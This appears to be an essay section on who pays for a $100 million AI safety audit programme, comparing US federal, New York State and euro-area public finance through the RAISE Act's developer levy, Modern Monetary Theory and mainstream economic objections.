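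In New York, the legislature would appropriate the money and the state would pay the auditors from taxes, charges and federal aid it had already received. The governor must propose a balanced budget, and the state borrows mainly for long-lived projects such as roads, so it would need a new tax or charge, a cut elsewhere or a withdrawal from its reserves. The state could easily afford the audits. The New York State Association of Counties' *SFY 2027 Enacted Budget County Impact Report* (2026) puts its total spending at $277 billion, about 2,800 times their cost.

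New York's finances also depend on decisions that it does not make. The New York State Assembly (2026) expects the state's federal receipts to fall by $8.7 billion in the 2026–27 fiscal year, or 87 times the cost of the audits. The governor's plan projected a surplus for that year, according to the New York State Senate (2026), but the New York State Assembly's *2026 YellowBook* (2026) reports that the governor's January estimates showed gaps of $6 billion in 2027–28, $9 billion in 2028–29 and $12.5 billion in 2029–30. A new audit office would have to defend its budget in each of those years.

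A euro-area country would also pay the auditors from its treasury's account. But the EU treaties bar the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks from lending directly to governments, so the country must raise the money by taxing or selling bonds. If investors doubt that it will repay, they charge more interest.

EU rules also limit national budgets. A country should keep its yearly deficit below 3% of its economic output and its public debt below 60%. Since 2024, governments have agreed multi-year limits on the growth of their net spending, which excludes interest and subtracts the revenue from new taxes. Paying for the auditors from the general budget would therefore raise a country's net spending, while paying for them with a new levy on developers would not. This gives a currency user another reason to choose a levy.

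In a country with an output of €500 billion, a programme costing about €90 million would raise the deficit by 0.018 percentage points. That would hardly matter by itself, but a finance minister near the deficit limit has to refuse many small requests.

The limits can also change in an emergency. During the pandemic, the EU suspended its deficit and debt limits and the ECB bought governments' bonds, which let Germany, Italy and France each spend about 10% of their output on support, as Tcherneva recounts. In 2012, ECB president Mario Draghi calmed the bond markets by promising to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, before the bank had bought any bonds under that promise. But Greece did not get the same support. A euro-area government can borrow cheaply in a crisis only if the ECB, which it does not control, decides to help.

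| | US federal government | New York State | Euro-area country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the money | Congress | State legislature | National parliament |
| Where the cash comes from | Taxes and bonds, which the central bank can later buy | Taxes, charges, federal aid and reserves | Taxes, charges and bonds |
| What could interrupt it | A government shutdown or the debt ceiling | A budget gap | A budget gap, EU limits or nervous investors |
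| $100 million as a share of public spending | About 0.0014% | About 0.04% | About 0.04%, if output is €500 billion and the government spends half of it |

### How New York pays for its AI office

New York has already had to decide who pays for AI oversight. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

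The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to pay for the law's administration. The Department of Financial Services charges them "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill did not include this charge and that California's law does not include one either.

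New York has in effect extended its method of paying for bank supervision to AI. The department already regulates more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial institutions, and it told the New York State Assembly that it is "fully funded through assessments on regulated entities" and gets nothing from the state's General Fund.

Developers must cover the cost of administering New York's RAISE Act through a levy, but the legislature still decides how much the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will run the act, can spend. The governor asked for $21.2 million for the new office. The legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). Because of the levy, this cut may have saved taxpayers little.

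DIGIT's job also extends beyond the RAISE Act. The department's acting head described it to legislators as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The act lets the department charge AI developers only for the costs of the act, so it is unclear who will pay for DIGIT's other work. Banks and insurers would have good reason to object if they had to pay for it. It is also unclear whether the levy can cover the AI enforcement unit that the attorney general announced on 17 November (EconoTimes (2026), *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

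Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, a technology lawyer named Marc Gilman, on 21 September, only a little more than three months before enforcement begins (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If every specialist cost $500,000 a year, DIGIT's whole budget would pay for about 20.

New York's legislators would probably have to change the law again before the department could charge developers for the $100 million audit programme. An early version of the RAISE Act would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. If ten developers paid for all of DIGIT and shared the costs equally, adding the programme would raise each one's bill from about $1 million a year to $11 million.

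### The argument of Modern Monetary Theory

MMT begins with the idea that money originates with the state. People want dollars partly because they have to pay their taxes in dollars, and they cannot do that until the government or its central bank has put dollars into circulation. MMT economists conclude that a government that issues its own currency must spend before it can tax. In their view, taxes create demand for the currency and remove spending power from the economy, but they do not finance government spending.

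Tcherneva traces much of this to the economist Abba Lerner, who set out a doctrine called functional finance in 1943. Lerner wanted to judge a budget by its results, above all full employment and stable prices, rather than by whether it balanced. Under his doctrine, the government should spend more or tax less when people are out of work, and do the opposite when prices rise too fast.

Stephanie Kelton, the best-known MMT economist and a former adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, says the federal government does not have to store up dollars before it pays people, just as a football stadium does not have to store up points before a match. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the journalist Nolan uses this comparison to argue that Washington does not need a fund of AI companies' shares to send money to Americans.

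A government that issues its currency can still run short of things to buy. Nersisyan distinguishes idle resources from those already in use. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government could have hired many unemployed people without taking them from private employers. When nearly everyone has a job, the government has to outbid other employers, which can push up wages and prices. It may then need to raise taxes so that private buyers spend less.

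A shortage can also affect one market while the rest of the economy has room to grow. Early in the pandemic, the government had plenty of money for masks, but more money could not produce them immediately. Nersisyan gives a later example that is closer to AI oversight. Congress funded infrastructure in 2021 and semiconductor factories in 2022, but shortages of skilled workers and materials then delayed the projects.

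MMT writing on AI has so far focused on jobs and public ownership, so applying the theory to AI oversight extends that work. Nolan does call for strict safety rules and monitoring, but does not work out what they would cost or who would do the work.

### What 200 specialists would otherwise do

The $100 million programme would employ 200 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads. MMT economists would focus less on the $100 million than on what those 200 people would otherwise be doing. This is a good question for any government, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do such work full-time.

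Hardly any of these specialists are unemployed. Suppose the programme hires 100 people who already work on safety, at developers or at private evaluators, another 60 who were making models more capable, and 40 new graduates who would have gone into other fields. The number of people working on safety rises by 100, not 200, so each additional person costs the programme $1 million. The 100 who were already working on safety may do more good as independent auditors, but the teams they left will catch fewer problems.

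The work of the 60 who were making models more capable is harder to value. The public loses something when they leave if faster AI progress would mostly bring better medicines and cheaper services, but slowing that progress slightly could be a benefit if it would mostly bring dangerous models sooner. An economist of either school would need a view about AI itself to say which is right.

The government could also push up pay without getting many more auditors. Suppose 2,000 people have suitable skills and the government's offers lead employers to pay each of them $50,000 more a year. Together they would earn another $100 million a year, as much as the whole programme costs, but the number of specialists would be the same. This would not show up in the national inflation rate, but universities and nonprofits could find it hard to keep their staff.

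By MMT's reasoning, a government should therefore start by increasing the supply of auditors. For example, it could spend $20 million of the first year's money on 200 training places at $100,000 each, and hire fewer auditors until the trainees were ready. It could also make it easier for foreign specialists to work in the country. New York and a euro-area government would have the same shortage of auditors and could use the same remedies, but they would need to raise the money.

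Taxes would help only if they freed people with the right skills. Ruml, who chaired the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the 1940s, warned that taxes "of the wrong kind" would leave too much demand in the economy. If Congress raised everyone's income tax slightly, people might eat out less, which would free waiters but not AI specialists. A $100 million levy on the largest developers would not free many specialists either, because companies that rich would pay it without cutting staff.

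### Objections from mainstream economists

Critics of MMT say it makes less difference than it seems. Nersisyan quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that large progressive programmes would cause inflation unless the government also raised taxes. The commentator Josh Barro makes the same point about an economy near full employment. Nersisyan replies that the government should first work out how a programme would affect inflation, because one that uses idle workers or lowers costs elsewhere may not need a tax increase. But Krugman and Barro are right that this exception is less useful when most people already have jobs.

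Taxes are also hard to use against inflation in practice. A central bank can raise interest rates within weeks, but a legislature may take a year to raise taxes, and its members know that voters dislike tax increases. American inflation reached about 9% in 2022 after very large pandemic spending, and Congress did not respond with a general tax increase. Economists disagree about how much of the inflation the spending caused, because supplies were also disrupted.

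Interest is a cost even for a government that can always pay it. Suppose that the United States borrowed $100 million at the end of each year for ten years at 4%, and borrowed the interest as well. It would then owe

$100 million × (1.04¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $1.2 billion

and would pay about $48 million a year in interest, almost half the cost of the programme. Creating money instead of selling bonds would not avoid this, because the Fed pays interest on the balances that banks hold with it. Federal interest costs are already around $1 trillion a year, and much of that money goes to people who are well off enough to own bonds.

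MMT economists reply that the central bank sets the interest rate, at least on short-term debt, so the government does not have to accept whatever rate investors demand. Tcherneva's main example is Japan, which had very high public debt and near-zero interest rates for decades. That experience counts against the claim that high debt soon leads to a crisis. But the Bank of Japan has been raising rates since 2024, after inflation returned, so Japan is no longer evidence that such debt stays cheap indefinitely.

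This raises a worry about central-bank independence. A central bank that keeps interest rates low to help the government cannot also raise them to fight inflation. During and after the Second World War, the Fed held down the government's borrowing costs and struggled to control inflation until a 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed it to raise rates. Politicians who believed that money was never a constraint might put similar pressure on the Fed. Many economists consider this the most serious risk of MMT, and Janet Yellen, a former head of the Fed, warned that applying the theory could have "dangerous consequences".

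The law also limits the Treasury's spending and borrowing. Congress must approve spending, the debt ceiling caps total borrowing, and the Fed may not buy new bonds directly from the Treasury to finance a deficit. Nersisyan acknowledges such limits but calls them self-imposed, since Congress could repeal them. That is correct, but the agency's officials would have to obey them until it did. In the autumn of 2025, much of the federal government shut down for 43 days because Congress failed to pass funding bills. A similar shutdown could send 200 auditors home while the developers continued to train their models.

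Finally, a budget limit forces politicians to choose what to fund. If a minister has to cancel a road to pay for auditors, somebody will ask whether the auditors are worth it. Without that pressure, a government may keep a useless programme for years, or give money to whoever lobbies hardest. MMT economists would replace the financial limit with an assessment of real resources and inflation, but this is easier to fudge than a fixed sum.

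Tcherneva's own account of the 2008 crisis gives this objection some support. Tcherneva cites an estimate that the Fed's emergency lending totaled $29 trillion, counting repeat loans each time banks took them out, while millions of homeowners faced foreclosure. Tcherneva blames political choices for this, not the government's ability to create money. But those choices suggest that powerful industries will try to benefit from that ability. In AI, a government with few financial limits might give developers more in subsidies and contracts than it spends on auditing them.

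### Where the two schools agree

The two schools would give almost the same advice about an audit programme of this size. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $100 million is one part in 70,000, too little to noticeably change inflation, interest rates or the national debt. The disagreement matters much more for something like the Green New Deal, a plan to remake the energy system. A programme costing 1% of American output would need roughly $300 billion a year, 3,000 times as much as the audit programme.

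They also agree that nobody can force the United States to default on debts in dollars. Tcherneva quotes the St. Louis Fed to this effect, and recalls that Alan Greenspan, a former head of the Fed, told Congress that the government could always pay pensions. Greenspan thought the harder question was whether the economy would produce enough goods and services for pensioners to buy. Similarly, Congress can always pay 200 auditors but can't be sure of finding that many good ones.

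A government may be able to afford a programme that is not worth having. Nersisyan makes this point about MMT, and mainstream economists would agree. In Gujarat, doubling the rate of factory inspections hardly improved compliance, and it would have done no better if the state had issued its own currency. The AI programme would be worth $100 million a year only if the auditors found dangers that developers had missed or hidden, and somebody then acted on the findings.

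New York and the euro-area country could also afford the audits, which would cost each about 0.04% of its public spending. The main difference is that their funding would be less secure in a recession, when tax revenue falls and a currency user often has to cut spending. An issuer can keep spending if its politicians want to. CAISI's small budget is therefore a political choice, and DIGIT's mostly is too.

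### Why an issuer might still charge developers

A government that does not need developers' money may still want them to pay for audits. Ruml thought taxes could discourage harmful behaviour, and economists of all kinds support charging companies for the costs they impose on others. If the public pays instead, part of the cost of making a dangerous product falls on people who never bought it.

The charge would influence developers only if it depended on what they did. A flat fee of $10 million gives a company no reason to be more careful. If the overseer instead charged $500 an hour for audits, a developer with clear records might need 10,000 hours and pay $5 million, while one with confused records and weak safeguards might need 40,000 hours and pay $20 million. The second company could save $15 million by improving. That is very little compared with the value of releasing a model a month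 earlier, so the charge could encourage good record-keeping but would not prevent a race to release models.

A levy can also win political support. Nolan argues this about Social Security, the federal pension scheme. Workers pay into it, so they feel they have earned their pensions. This makes the scheme hard to cut, even though a government that issues its currency could pay the pensions without a special tax. Voters might likewise prefer an AI overseer that costs them nothing. But developers who pay for it may feel entitled to influence its work, as drug makers do when they renegotiate the FDA's fees.

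A government that issues its currency can avoid much of this problem by separating the charge on developers from the overseer's budget. Congress could appropriate $100 million for the auditors and send the developers' payments to the Treasury's general account. If a large developer went bankrupt or refused to pay, the auditors would still get their salaries. Developers could not bargain over the work by threatening to withhold payment, though they could still lobby Congress. New York could do the same, but it would have to cover any shortfall in payments from elsewhere in its balanced budget.

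### When a government needs AI companies' taxes

A government can depend on AI companies even if they do not pay for its auditors. Suppose a state collects $5 billion a year in taxes from AI companies and their employees. If its overseer blocked a major model and that revenue fell by 10%, the state would lose $500 million, five times the cost of the audit programme. The auditors' salaries might be safe, but the governor would have to find other money for schools and hospitals.

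New York already has this problem in finance, because it depends heavily on taxes from Wall Street while its own department supervises many of the companies. California, where several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, would lose more from a slump in AI than New York would. A state can also fear that a company will leave. The RAISE Act reduces that danger because it covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its business in New York.

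Public ownership could create a stronger version of the same conflict. In June 2026 Nolan criticised Sanders's proposal for the federal government to take half the shares of the big AI companies and hold them in a fund for all Americans. Nolan fears that people would start thinking like investors and lose interest in rules that might reduce the companies' profits. The union pension trustees whom Nolan mentions have a similar conflict when they own shares in companies that resist unions. A tax gives the public a weaker interest in the companies' success because it has no share price for people to follow. But a finance minister who has already committed next year's revenue from the tax may also be reluctant to support rules that could reduce profits.

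A government that issues its currency does not need AI companies' taxes in the same way, so according to MMT it should find strict regulation easier. But it has other reasons to be lenient, since federal politicians care about growth, share prices, campaign donations and competition with China. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost no income by closing a reactor, yet its officials delayed the shutdown of Davis-Besse partly to protect the owner's finances.

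The current dispute between New York and Washington also shows that a government's financial freedom does not determine how strictly it regulates. New York, which must balance its budget, is about to enforce its own law on frontier developers. President Trump, whose government issues the dollar, signed an order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Spangler reports. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

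A state that expects a lot of revenue from AI could reduce its dependence by saving part of that revenue. If it put half of the $5 billion into a reserve each year, it would have $2.5 billion after one year, enough to replace the $500 million loss for five years. Its overseer could then stop a dangerous model without forcing an immediate cut in public services, provided the legislature hadn't already spent the reserve on something else.
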